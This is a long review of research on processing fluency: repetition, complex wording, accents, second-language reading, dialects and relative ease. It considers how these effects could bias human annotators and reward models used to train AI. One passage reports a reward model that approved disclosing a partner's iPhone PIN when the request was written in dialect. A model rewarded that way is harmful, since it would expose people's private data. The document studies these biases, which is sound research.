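A reviewer notes in the published *Peer Review File* for Ye and colleagues' article that colour contrast has had a smaller effect on belief than repetition. Some researchers have concluded that conceptual fluency influences belief more than perceptual fluency does. The reviewer objects that a fair comparison would need a colour change and a repetition that make statements feel equally easy to process. Otherwise, colour contrast may have had a smaller effect only because the experiments used a weak change in colour.

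### What changes during the judgment

Answers alone can't show whether repetition gives people more apparent evidence for a statement or just makes them readier to say "true". To separate these possibilities, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, analysed response times with a diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "true" or "false".

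Repetition could affect three parts of this process:

- The drift rate is the average speed and direction in which evidence accumulates.
- The starting point is how close the person is to "true" before she has gathered any evidence. A start nearer to "true" is a response bias.
- The nondecision time covers everything else, such as reading the statement and pressing a key.

A biased start and a change in drift can produce the same answers. If a person has no evidence either way and starts 55% of the way from "false" to "true", she answers "true" 55% of the time. If she starts exactly halfway, the probability is

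$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-va}},$$

where $v$ is the drift rate, $a$ is the distance between the boundaries, and the noise has a standard deviation of one. This also gives 55% when $va$ is 0.2. But in the basic model the biased start makes "true" answers faster than "false" ones, while the drift makes both equally fast, so response times can separate the two.

In the first experiment, 75 people judged repeated and new statements after ten minutes and after a week. For repeated statements, evidence accumulated faster towards "true", people started closer to "true", and the nondecision time was shorter. These effects were weaker after a week.

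In the second experiment, 81 people read a question and then judged a one-word answer to it. Some questions were repeated, and people read those faster. When Stump and colleagues analysed only the time people took to judge the answer, repetition no longer affected the drift rate, but the bias towards "true" remained. When they included the reading time, repetition affected the drift rate again. They suggest people may begin gathering evidence while they are still reading the question.

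A person may lean towards "true" before she has finished considering a familiar claim. It is hard to attribute both this bias and faster reading to one cause. Fluency predicts faster reading, but the bias could also come from recognition.

### Repeated claims in annotation

The two answers about popping ears make the same claims in the same order, so the annotator's belief in the explanation may grow as she reads the second. This gives her no reason to choose either answer, because both give the same explanation. If she scored each answer separately, both scores could rise. The second answer might also have a small advantage if the first has made its steps easier to follow. Developers can balance this out by varying which answer comes first.

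Having read about cabin pressure before shouldn't make her favour the familiar answer much either. Rewording did not significantly reduce the effect of repetition in Ye and colleagues' analysis, so her earlier reading should make the claims more believable in both versions. If she still believes the familiar answer more, the difference would have to come mainly from its easier wording, as it came from easier-to-read colours in Reber and Schwarz's experiment.

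Repetition can affect an annotator's choice between responses when only one of them makes the repeated claim. Suppose one response states its main conclusion at the start, explains it, and repeats it in a closing summary. The annotator judges the response immediately, when the effect of repetition is largest, but she can also notice the repetition. Koch and Zerback tested this with a newspaper interview in which the speaker said up to seven times that small loans had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust in him and their belief in the claim. An annotator may likewise see the closing summary as padding, so it could help or harm the response.

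Claims from earlier tasks are a greater concern, because the annotator may not remember where she read them. Suppose one response contains a specialist claim that she read once, a week ago, and the other contains one that is new to her. If she can't check either, Henderson and colleagues' figures suggest about a 56% chance that she would find the familiar claim more believable. The effect on her overall choice should be smaller, because she also considers clarity, completeness and the other claims.

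The effect of repetition also depends on what the annotator did with the claim last week. If she judged its accuracy then, that should have weakened the effect at first, but Ye and colleagues report that this protection disappears after about two days. If she learned that the claim was false, the effect may reverse. If she was only comparing tone, she would have had neither protection. A model that often makes the same specialist error could expose its annotators to it dozens of times, and those who never check it may gradually become more willing to accept it.

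Some claims are common in the culture before the annotator starts work. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010) argue that familiarity can make a statement seem more valid even when the familiarity doesn't come from explicit repetition. Hassan and Barber cite a survey in which 48% of teachers in Great Britain and 46% in the Netherlands believed that people use only ten percent of their brains. If one response repeats this myth and another corrects it, an annotator who shares the belief may choose the false response. Repetition is probably only part of why people believe such claims, since they also learn them from teachers and others they trust.

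Annotators' preference for culturally common claims could look like typicality bias, because a base model may assign those claims a high probability. But typicality bias is a preference between *equally useful* responses, and a response that repeats a myth is less useful than one that corrects it. Researchers who check usefulness with accuracy ratings from the same annotators could miss this difference, because annotators who believe a myth would also rate it as accurate.

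## Plain and complex wording, and how intelligent the writer seems

An annotator who can't check a specialist claim may judge it partly by how competent the writer seems. Students often assume that long words make them seem more competent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds said they looked in a thesaurus for more complex words.

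Writers who use long words to seem intelligent have some reason to expect this to work. Intelligence and vocabulary are correlated, and Oppenheimer cites a study in which students who used more long words in their assignments also got higher exam grades. Readers may also assume, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed, that writers avoid obscurity where they can, and conclude that a text that is still hard to read must contain hard ideas. But if readers take ease of reading as a sign of the writer's ability, long words should make the writer seem less intelligent.

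### Oppenheimer's experiments

In the first experiment, 71 students each read one excerpt from a personal statement for a graduate course in English literature. Some read the original. Others read a highly complex version, in which Oppenheimer had replaced nearly every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. The rest read a moderately complex version with a third as many replacements. For example, "know literature well" became "recognize literature satisfactorily".

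Students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The average was 0.67 for the original, −0.17 for the moderately complex version and −2.1 for the highly complex one. The quality of the original essay didn't detectably affect this pattern.

However, "recognize literature" misuses "recognize", so students may have been reacting to bad writing instead of long words. Oppenheimer's second experiment used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, one much more complex than the other. Thirty-nine students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The simpler translation averaged 6.5 and the complex one 5.6 when students knew the author was Descartes, and 4.7 and 4.0 when they thought the author was anonymous. Knowing the author was Descartes raised ratings about twice as much as the simpler translation did.

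The complex translation could still have been the work of a clumsier translator. In the third experiment, Oppenheimer simplified a text by taking part of a sociology dissertation abstract and replacing words of nine or more letters with shorter synonyms. The 85 students rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent, at 4.80 on average compared with 4.26 for the original. The effect size d was 0.44, so a random rating of the simplified version would be higher than a random rating of the original about 62% of the time. If mechanical replacement were the problem, the simplified version should have been rated lower.

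The fourth experiment kept the words the same and changed the font. Fifty-one students read a personal statement in either Times New Roman or an italic display font that was hard to read. They rated the author's intelligence at 4.50 in Times New Roman and 4.04 in the italic font.

For the fifth experiment, Oppenheimer waited until the department's printer was low on toner and used it to print faint, streaky copies of another essay. This time, the 27 students rated the author as more intelligent when the text was harder to read, at 5.0 for a faint copy and 4.0 for a normal one. Oppenheimer attributes this to readers overcorrecting for the low toner because it was such an obvious cause of difficulty. The effect size was 1.09, more than twice that of the font, but with so few students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9.

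The font experiment complicates this explanation. Oppenheimer printed the instructions and rating scales in the same font as the essay so that students wouldn't think the author had chosen it. The five students he interviewed afterwards all attributed the font to the experimenter, yet students who read the essay in that font gave its author lower ratings. Perhaps readers also have to notice that a font is slowing them down before they correct for it.

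Oppenheimer calls the effect of needless complexity "extremely robust", but the statistics are less convincing. Psychologists usually look for a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than 5% of the time if wording had no effect. The published statistics give p-values of about 0.09 for the three versions of the personal statements, 0.06 for the translations, 0.05 for the dissertation and 0.10 for the font, using tests that allow for a difference in either direction. A test for a steady decline across the three versions of the personal statements gives about 0.04. The easier text did better in all four experiments, so a real effect is likely unless other experiments failed and went unreported. But there is no well-known direct replication, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

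It is also uncertain whether ease of understanding explains the effect of complexity. In the first three experiments, students rated how difficult the text was to understand, but these ratings significantly accounted for the effect only in the first experiment.

### When difficulty seems appropriate

Galak and Nelson reported in 2011 that difficulty can also improve judgments of a text. Their abstract, reproduced in the kitchen table math blog post *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013), describes three studies in which people rated the quality of written text. People rated difficult text more highly when they thought its source wanted to inform rather than entertain them. Galak and Nelson argue that people expect some content to be difficult, and may then see ease as a lack of quality. They varied difficulty through fonts and facial feedback (sensations from people's own expressions), so their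 result doesn't show that long words have the same effect.

A reader's purpose could therefore change how she responds to an explanation. Someone reading about popping ears for amusement may resent the term "tympanic membrane", while someone looking for an authoritative answer may find it reassuring, even though it means the same thing as "eardrum".

Genre also affects how much complexity people expect. In *Even laypeople use legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked people to write laws and unofficial legal texts about equally complex ideas. The laws had more convoluted sentences, and the researchers suggest that these signal the law's authority. Personal statements have no such convention, and Oppenheimer suspected that his readers knew applicants often use long words to impress.

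Complex wording is sometimes a valid cue that research is reliable. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* compares the wording of published studies with the results of 299 preregistered replications. Studies that replicated tended to have more detailed and complex prose. It may therefore be reasonable for readers to give such prose a little extra credit, although the detail could be more informative than the vocabulary.

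Oppenheimer's conclusion applies only to *needless* complexity. He accepts that a long word can be the best choice when it is more precise or concise. "Eustachian tube" is shorter than "the tube that links the ear to the throat", and readers can look it up. He also expects specialists to find jargon easier than other readers do, and perhaps to take a writer who avoids it for an outsider.

### Science, medicine, law and news

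More recent research uses published texts. The general science journal *PNAS* asks authors to summarise their papers for non-specialists. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, had GPT-4 write similar summaries from the abstracts of 800 papers. About 76% of the words in GPT-4's summaries were in a dictionary of everyday English, compared with 70% in the authors' summaries.

Markowitz then chose the pairs of summaries that differed most in their use of common words and showed American adults one summary from each of several pairs. In one experiment, 274 people each read three summaries from a set of five pairs. In the other, 250 people each read five from a set of 20 pairs. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate the scientist who wrote each summary.

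| Rating of the writer | Simple, 5 pairs | Complex, 5 pairs | Simple, 20 pairs | Complex, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |
| Credibility | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |
| Average of the three | 4.81 | 4.68 | 4.86 | 4.87 |

In both experiments, people rated the writers of the simple summaries as slightly less intelligent than the writers of the complex ones. They also rated the simple writers as more credible and trustworthy in the experiment with five pairs, but neither of those differences was statistically significant in the one with 20 pairs. All these differences were small. The version people read explained about half a percent of the variation in intelligence ratings, so a random rating for a complex summary has about a 54% chance of being higher than a random rating for a simple one.

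These results conflict with Oppenheimer's dissertation experiment, and with earlier research Markowitz cites in which simple words made scientists seem more intelligent. The choice of texts may explain the difference. Substituting words from a thesaurus makes a text harder to read without adding information, whereas a scientist's own summary may use technical terms to convey something the simpler version leaves out. GPT-4 also wrote new summaries instead of editing the scientists' own, so the two versions in a pair may have differed in content. Even so, Markowitz's finding on intelligence has better statistical support than Oppenheimer's, because Markowitz preregistered both his experiments and got the same result from two separate groups.

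People also described the research more accurately after reading the simple summaries, as scored by two language models. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (2026), people answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly after reading reports simplified by ChatGPT, compared with 62% after reading the originals. The improvement was largest for discharge summaries and not statistically significant for pathology reports.

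Experts may notice when simplifying a text removes content. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (2025) reports that model-edited Korean consent forms had shorter sentences and fewer difficult words, but experts rated the descriptions of risks and the forms overall lower. Ratings for the descriptions of benefits and alternatives didn't change significantly. Neither medical study measured how competent the writer seemed, so they don't show whether readers would think less of a model that writes plainly.

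But experts don't necessarily prefer complex writing. For *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2023) gave lawyers contract excerpts in either traditional legal language or a simplified version with the same meaning. One group took a comprehension test, and they understood and remembered less of the traditional version. This group had 105 American lawyers, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. Another group rated the simplified contracts as better overall, just as enforceable, and more likely to get a client's signature. Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a blog post on contract writing, argues that flaws in the study's design make it misleading.

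News readers also favour simple wording. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed more than 30,000 experiments in which the *Washington Post* and the website Upworthy tested different headlines on their readers. Simpler headlines attracted more clicks. In a follow-up experiment, members of the public paid more attention to simple headlines than complex ones, but professional writers did not.

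A click shows that a reader is interested in a story, but not how intelligent they think its writer is. An annotator has to read both answers, so she can't skip the complex one as a news reader might. But if she skims it, she may miss its strengths. Annotators hired for their writing experience may be less likely to do this.

### Three kinds of simplicity

These researchers mean different things by "simple". Oppenheimer's essay and dissertation experiments mainly changed word length. According to an MIT account of the legal research, much of the difficulty of legal writing comes from sentence structure, because lawyers often put long definitions in the middle of sentences. Markowitz combined the share of common words, an informal style and a readability formula into a single index.

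His readability formula was Flesch Reading Ease, which gives higher scores to easier text:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

The opening of the familiar ear answer has short words, predictable wording and a clear structure. Each rewrite below mainly changes one of these.

| Main change | Sentence | Letters per word | Flesch score |
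|---|---|---|---|
| None | As the plane climbs, the air pressure in the cabin drops. | 4.1 | 96 |
| Longer words | As the aircraft gains altitude, the pressure inside the cabin decreases. | 5.5 | 50 |
| Less predictable words | As the plane climbs, the press of air in the cabin ebbs. | 3.6 | 103 |
| Tangled structure | The pressure that the air that the cabin holds has drops as the plane climbs. | 4.1 | 96 |

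The tangled sentence gets the same score as the original, and "the press of air in the cabin ebbs" gets the highest score. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so its scores don't reflect what makes these two sentences awkward. "As the aircraft gains altitude" gets a much lower score, but most readers would find its wording ordinary.

Counting common words doesn't fully measure how predictable a text is. Schwarz and colleagues point out that some word combinations feel more familiar than others, depending on the reader's native language. Most English speakers expect "salt and pepper" rather than "pepper and salt", though the words are the same. A word can also be less common without being much longer. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* describes an experiment that makes a text harder by replacing words such as "reject"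 with words such as "falsify", which is only one letter longer.

Formality is a separate property of wording. Nath (2007), in *Expectation States*, investigated whether people treat formal words as a sign of competence, and defined formal words as those most likely to appear in a textbook. By that definition, a formal word can be highly predictable in the right context, as "altitude" is in an answer about flying.

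It is unclear whether Oppenheimer's readers responded to the length, predictability or accuracy of the wording. "Recognize literature satisfactorily" is longer than "know literature well", but also less predictable and less accurate. In the dissertation experiment, "institutional development" became "societal advance", which is shorter but probably less predictable. Students still rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent, so short words may help even when the phrasing is a little odd.

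An answer full of textbook phrases can have a high log-likelihood under a base model even if its words are long, so an annotator who favours probable text doesn't necessarily favour plain text.

### Which answer would sound expert?

If the guidelines ask the annotator which response sounds more expert, long words alone probably won't help. Suppose one answer opens with "As the aeroplane ascends, atmospheric compression within the compartment diminishes". A reader who saw only that answer might conclude that the subject was difficult, but an annotator comparing it with the familiar answer would see that the complicated wording was unnecessary and have good reason to blame the writer.

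Accurate technical language has a better chance of seeming expert. An answer that named the Eustachian tube and explained what it does might seem slightly more expert than the familiar answer, as the scientists' own summaries did in Markowitz's experiments. She might still find the familiar answer more credible. If she could record only one overall preference, these judgments could cancel out, as they nearly did in Markowitz's experiment with 20 pairs. Her choice would then depend heavily on whether the guidelines emphasised expertise or clarity.

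The unusual ear answer doesn't fit either case. Its words are mostly short and its only jargon is "membrane", so it wouldn't sound technical. The phrase "thins its air" could seem inventive or careless. Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that the answer's difficulty would make the writer seem less intelligent, but he never tested unusual prose that is well written.

Guidelines could encourage "the pressure inside the cabin decreases" if they emphasise expertise, or "the air pressure in the cabin drops" if they emphasise clarity. Both phrases are conventional, and a base model would probably assign either one a higher probability than "thins its air". Annotators could therefore disagree about how technical an answer should sound and still all choose predictable wording.

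## Accents, unfamiliar language and second-language readers

An annotator who reads "a climbing cabin thins its air" might suspect the writer learned English as a second language. She might trust the answer less because the phrasing is hard to follow, or because she thinks less of foreign writers. Psychologists have tried to separate these two causes in experiments on foreign accents.

### Accented trivia

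Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, played 45 recorded trivia statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can", to 28 native speakers of American English. Three of the recorded speakers were native, three had a mild foreign accent and three had a heavy one. Each listener heard 15 statements in each type of voice and marked how true each one seemed on a 14-centimetre line.

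The experimenter told listeners that the speakers were only reading out statements she had given them. To make this convincing, she had the listeners record five statements themselves, and told them only afterwards which were true. The listeners therefore had no reason to treat a speaker's background as evidence of whether a statement was true.

Listeners still believed the accented statements less. The average mark was 7.59 centimetres for native voices, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones, a drop of about 5% of the line. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that listeners mistook difficulty understanding the speech for a sign that the statement was false.

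In a second experiment, they told 27 other listeners that the study was about how difficulty in understanding speakers affects belief. The listeners also rated how hard each speaker was to understand. This time, they believed mildly accented statements (7.52) as much as native ones (7.47), but still believed heavily accented statements less (6.90). The warning may have helped people discount a small difficulty but not a large one. But each group had only three voices, and the mild and heavy accents came from mostly different native languages, so the particular speakers could also explain the difference.

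### Replications

Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, repeated the accent experiment with 65 students, who heard native English, Brazilian and Korean speakers. Accent had no detectable effect on belief. They also added background noise to recordings of a native speaker. Listeners found the noisier recordings harder to understand but believed them just as much, although these experiments had only 12 to 26 participants each.

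In another of their experiments, 60 students heard product reviews from native and foreign speakers and estimated what each product should cost. A separate group had rated the foreign speakers as harder to understand, at 3.54 on a seven-point scale against 1.05 for the native speakers. Positive reviews raised the price estimates, so the students were paying attention, but the reviewer's accent made no difference.

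A 2021 study by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found a much larger effect than the original study. *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2021 study and reports a preregistered replication. In the 2021 study, 220 British people first listened to eight short stories, in either British or Polish accents. They then rated trivia statements in both accents from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Those who had heard British voices first gave British-accented statements an average rating of 60 and Polish-accented ones 38. Among those who had heard Polish voices first, the gap was 14 points instead of 22. This group also understood Polish-accented speech better, correctly writing down about 52 of 60 words, compared with 36 in the other group.

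Barlow and colleagues used the same recordings with 216 people and found no effect of accent on belief. But their listeners wrote down about 50 words whichever accent they had heard first, and may have had more everyday experience with accents than the original participants. As Barlow and colleagues acknowledge, if the listeners had little trouble understanding the Polish speakers, the difficulty account would also predict little disbelief.

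Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, added foreign accents to the standard truth-effect experiment. Sixty Italians heard 40 statements, did arithmetic for five minutes, then rated those statements and 40 new ones from 1 to 6. One group heard only native speakers, while the other heard 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries, which made it harder to get used to any one accent.

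Repetition raised the average rating by about the same amount in both groups, from 3.58 to 4.17 in the native group and from 3.50 to 4.15 in the foreign group. Accent had no significant effect on belief in new statements. Lorenzoni and colleagues argue that these results count against the difficulty account. But listeners in the foreign group didn't reliably rate their speakers as harder to understand, which weakens their evidence. With only 60 people in two groups, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

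| Experiment | Listeners | Drop in belief for foreign accents, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, no warning | 28 | 5% |
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, with warning | 27 | None for mild accents, 4% for heavy ones |
| Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, after British voices | About half of 220 | 22% |
| Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, after Polish voices | About half of 220 | 14% |
| Barlow and colleagues | 216 | Under 2%, not significant |
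| Lorenzoni and colleagues, new statements | 60 | 2%, not significant |

An accent doesn't reliably make a statement less believable. Any effect probably depends on how hard listeners find the speech to understand, but Souza and Markman's results show that difficulty alone doesn't always reduce belief.

### Difficulty or prejudice?

Telling listeners that a speaker is only passing on someone else's message removes one reason for disbelief, the assumption that foreigners know less. Listeners can still dislike a voice because they associate it with a group they dislike. To separate the effect of prejudice from the effect of an accent being hard to understand, researchers need to change one while holding the other constant.

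Background noise makes speech harder to understand without changing who is speaking, but listeners may discount the difficulty because its cause is obvious. Hearing Polish voices in advance is subtler, and it can make later speech easier to understand while the speakers remain Polish. The smaller gap in the 2021 study therefore supports the difficulty account, but Barlow and colleagues didn't reproduce it.

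A 2022 experiment that Lorenzoni and colleagues describe changed the supposed speaker but not the words. People read trivia statements that the researchers attributed to either a native or a foreign speaker. The text was equally easy to read in both cases, but people believed the statements more when they were attributed to the foreign speaker. The researchers suggest that people are lenient towards foreign speakers, who might know things the reader doesn't.

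Some researchers measure prejudice directly. Barlow and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with stereotypes about Polish migrants. Those who agreed more gave lower truth ratings to British-accented and Polish-accented statements alike, so the stereotypes didn't explain any extra distrust of Polish speakers. In Lorenzoni and colleagues' study, a separate group rated the foreign speakers as less competent and less honest than the native ones, but these ratings didn't help predict which statements the main participants believed.

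Prejudice can also make speech *seem* harder to understand. *Comprehension under threat* (Shum, Tse and Wright, 2026) studied 691 Cantonese-speaking students in Hong Kong. Students who felt more threatened by Mainland Chinese people rated Mainlanders' Cantonese as harder to understand and the speakers as less competent. The paper also cites an experiment in which listeners found the same recording of standard American English harder to understand when it came with a photograph of an Asian face instead of a white one. Difficulty ratings may therefore partly measure prejudice. Counting how many words listeners write down correctly is a better test of comprehension, because people with negative attitudes can transcribe foreign speech accurately and still call it hard to follow.

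Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026) report in *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* that the effect of ease of understanding on employability ratings depends on what listeners believe about accented speakers.

The clearest design would vary the wording and the writer's stated background independently. For the ear answers, researchers could show people either the familiar or the unusual wording and say that either a native or a non-native speaker wrote it. If difficulty matters, the unusual wording should get lower ratings regardless of who is said to have written it. If prejudice matters, both wordings should get lower ratings when people are told a non-native speaker wrote them.

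An annotator usually knows that a model wrote both answers, so prejudice against a foreign author is less likely to affect her ratings. But she may still associate certain phrasing with people she considers less educated or less competent, and rate an answer lower for using it.

### Unfamiliar wording, names and scripts

Written text has no accent, but it can show other signs that the writer is using a second language, such as a missing article or an odd preposition. The 2022 experiment changed only the supposed source of each statement, so it can't show how readers respond to these features. If they slow a reader down, she may believe the statement less, but leniency towards the writer may lead her to believe it more.

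An annotator also has more reason to penalize a grammatical error than an accent. A messenger's pronunciation of "camel" has no bearing on whether a statement about camels is true. But a grammatical error in a model's answer is a flaw in the writing, so an annotator can fairly mark the answer down for clarity, though not for accuracy.

Unfamiliar names can cause a similar problem. Lev-Ari and Keysar cite 2009 research by Song and Schwarz in which things with hard-to-pronounce names seemed riskier. Suppose one answer tells the traveller to try "the Valsalva manoeuvre" and another tells him to pinch his nose and blow gently. The technique is the same, but the first answer may sound more dangerous to an annotator who has never heard of the name.

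*Illusory truth effect across languages and scripts* (Navarrete, 2024) reports two experiments that tested whether repeating a statement still increases belief in it when the language changes. In these experiments, 80 Italian and 66 Greek speakers read 60 trivia statements in English, their weaker language. After some arithmetic, they rated the truth of the same statements and 60 new ones, either in English again or in their native language. People responded faster when a statement reappeared in the same language, which suggests that it was easier to process. But repetition increased belief by about the same amount whether or not the language changed, even for the Greek speakers, whose two languages use different alphabets.

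If the truth effect came from how easily people read the exact words, it should have been larger when the language stayed the same. These results suggest that familiarity with the meaning matters more, as the referential theory predicts. *Truth-by-repetition across languages* (De keersmaecker, Unkelbach and Roets, 2024) also found that the effect can cross from one language to another. In five experiments with 1,344 people in Belgium, Spain, the United States and Mexico, the effect was as strong in a second language as in a native one.

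Repetition may make statements seem true for less time in a second language. In *Foreign language reduces the longevity of the repetition-based truth effect*, Nadarevic, Plier and colleagues (2018) compared Hungarian and English statements with native speakers of Hungarian. Language didn't change the effect in their first experiment, but they conclude overall that it fades sooner in a foreign language.

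A bilingual annotator who has read a claim in Italian may therefore find it more believable in English.

### Annotators who read in a second language

So far the unfamiliar language has belonged to the speaker or the text. The annotator may herself be reading in a second language, and wording that a base model finds predictable may then be unexpected to her. Her reading effort should depend on her own expectations. If the model assigns a word the probability $p_{\text{model}}$ and she assigns it $p_{\text{reader}}$, the model underestimates her surprisal by

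$$\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{reader}}}$$

bits. For example, a model might assign "way" a probability of 0.5 after "until the canal running down to the throat gives". If an annotator who doesn't know the expression "gives way" assigns it 0.05, the difference is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

Second-language readers can also find a rarer word easier than a common one. "Tympanic membrane" is rarer in English than "eardrum", but an Italian annotator might find it easier because the Italian term is "membrana timpanica". She might therefore find a more technical answer easier to read.

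Wilcox and colleagues' estimates of 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit come from people reading in their native language. A second-language reader might slow down by a different amount for each extra bit, or her reading time might depend more on whether she knows the individual words. Researchers could measure this by comparing how long native and second-language annotators take to read the same responses.

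*People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language* (Muda, Pennycook and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments with 570 proficient bilinguals. False headlines seemed more believable in the foreign language in both experiments. True headlines seemed less believable in one and equally believable in the other. The result for false headlines suggests that harder reading doesn't always lower belief. A second-language annotator may have more trouble telling good claims from bad ones, which would make her choices less informative even if they didn't favour either style.

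When native and second-language readers find different phrases easier to read, their preferences could partly cancel out in the reward model. But common words and textbook phrases may be easier for both groups.

Developers reveal little about who their annotators are. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out that the public evidence for most preference datasets consists of limited documentation, developers' technical reports and general surveys of online workers. Some researchers have begun to recruit annotators from more countries, but country alone is a poor guide to reading experience. An annotator in Manila or Nairobi may have used English since childhood, while one in Chicago may have learned it recently. To study these differences, developers would need to record annotators' first languages, proficiency and dialects.

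### Dialects and reward models

A dialect that is easy for one native speaker can be unfamiliar to another. Mire and colleagues examined how reward models treat African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They compared it with White Mainstream English, their term for what most people call standard American English.

Researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They used computer programs to rewrite the texts in African American Language, applying rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 reward models were less accurate at picking the preferred response in the rewritten texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

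Some errors were serious. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred a response that gave out a number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching responses in White Mainstream English and African American Language. Every reward model scored the White Mainstream English responses higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. These come from paired comparisons, so they don't convert to percentages in the usual way. The models still scored White Mainstream English higher when the prompt was in African American Language, so training on their scores would make a model less likely to answer users in their own dialect.

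The results changed with human-written text. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs, mostly social media posts that people had rewritten in White Mainstream English. Six reward models scored White Mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were unlike normal training data and had no prompts, which may explain part of the change. Awkward wording in the program-written text may also explain part of it. In an earlier study, speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of one program's text at only about 3 out of 5 on average, so reward models could have been giving lower scores for awkwardness as well as dialect.

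*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found an inconsistent pattern too. Every reward model it tested scored standard English higher on some topics and African American English higher on others. Words and word pieces that appeared only in the dialect versions also received higher scores on average than those that appeared only in the standard versions. This is hard to explain if reward models simply penalise words that are rare in standard writing, and the bias seems to depend on the surrounding text.

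Neither study identifies ease of reading as the cause. A reward model has no feeling of ease to misattribute. It could have learned to penalize the dialect from annotators who found it hard to read, or from annotators prejudiced against its speakers. Mire and colleagues cite research showing that annotators are more likely to label tweets in African American Language as offensive. They also found little of the dialect in preference datasets, so a reward model may score it poorly because it was trained on few examples.

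The language model that a developer turns into a reward model may already be biased against speakers of some dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked language models to rate people's traits from their tweets, without mentioning dialect. The models more often gave people who tweeted in African American English low scores for positive traits and high scores for negative ones.

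Expectations about how a chatbot should write could also contribute. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suitable for its role than one that used standard English. These speakers presumably had little difficulty reading the dialect.

Researchers could test whether ease of reading matters by having speakers and non-speakers of the dialect compare the same human-written pairs. They would need to record the annotators' choices, reading times and attitudes towards the dialect. If the penalty came from difficulty, then among annotators with the same attitudes, it should be largest for those who read the dialect most slowly.

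## Side-by-side comparison and relative ease

A traveller who reads only the unusual ear answer may not notice that it is slow to read. An annotator is more likely to notice because she sees the familiar answer next to it. Some psychologists think such differences in ease affect judgments more than the ease of a text in itself. They study relative fluency, or how easy something is to process compared with what surrounds it or with what a person expected.

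Wänke and Hansen illustrate the idea with a barbell. Someone who expects a heavy barbell and lifts one thinks little of it, but would notice if it turned out to be a plastic dummy. They argue that people should respond more to a change in ease than to the level of ease, because a change is easier to detect and more likely to mean that the situation has changed and needs to be reassessed.

### Easier than expected

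The idea comes from research on memory. In 1998 Whittlesea and Williams asked people to read a list of items aloud and say which ones they had already seen in the experiment. Some items were ordinary words, such as "bottle", some were nonsense, such as "tlamnic", and others looked like nonsense but sounded like real words, such as "phrawg" (frog).

People took longer to process items like "phrawg" than ordinary words, yet they more often said, wrongly, that they had seen the "phrawg" items before. If ease alone made things feel familiar, the ordinary words should have caused more of these mistakes. Whittlesea and Williams proposed a process called discrepancy attribution, in which the spelling of "phrawg" leads people to expect difficulty, the word turns out to be easy to say, and they explain their surprise by assuming they have seen the word before.

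In 2008, Hansen and Wänke tested a similar idea with attitudes. They asked people for either two or eight arguments about whether to allow voting over the internet. Two arguments are easier to think of than eight, so people who list two in favour usually end up more supportive than people who list eight. Participants first did four other tasks, which became either steadily harder or steadily easier, so they expected the fifth task, listing the arguments, to be hard or easy too. The number of arguments affected their attitudes only when the difficulty of listing them didn't match this expectation.

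Participants reported the same level of ease whether or not they had expected it. Wänke and Hansen conclude that context mainly changes whether people *use* a feeling of ease, and has less effect on how strong the feeling is. If so, an annotator who reads the familiar ear answer alone could find it just as easy, but she would be less likely to treat that ease as a reason to rate it highly. Asking annotators how easy each answer was to read wouldn't reveal this difference.

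### Lists of old and new statements

Reber and Schwarz first linked easy reading to belief in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue. Each student saw both kinds, so the clearer statements may have seemed truer partly because the others were harder to read.

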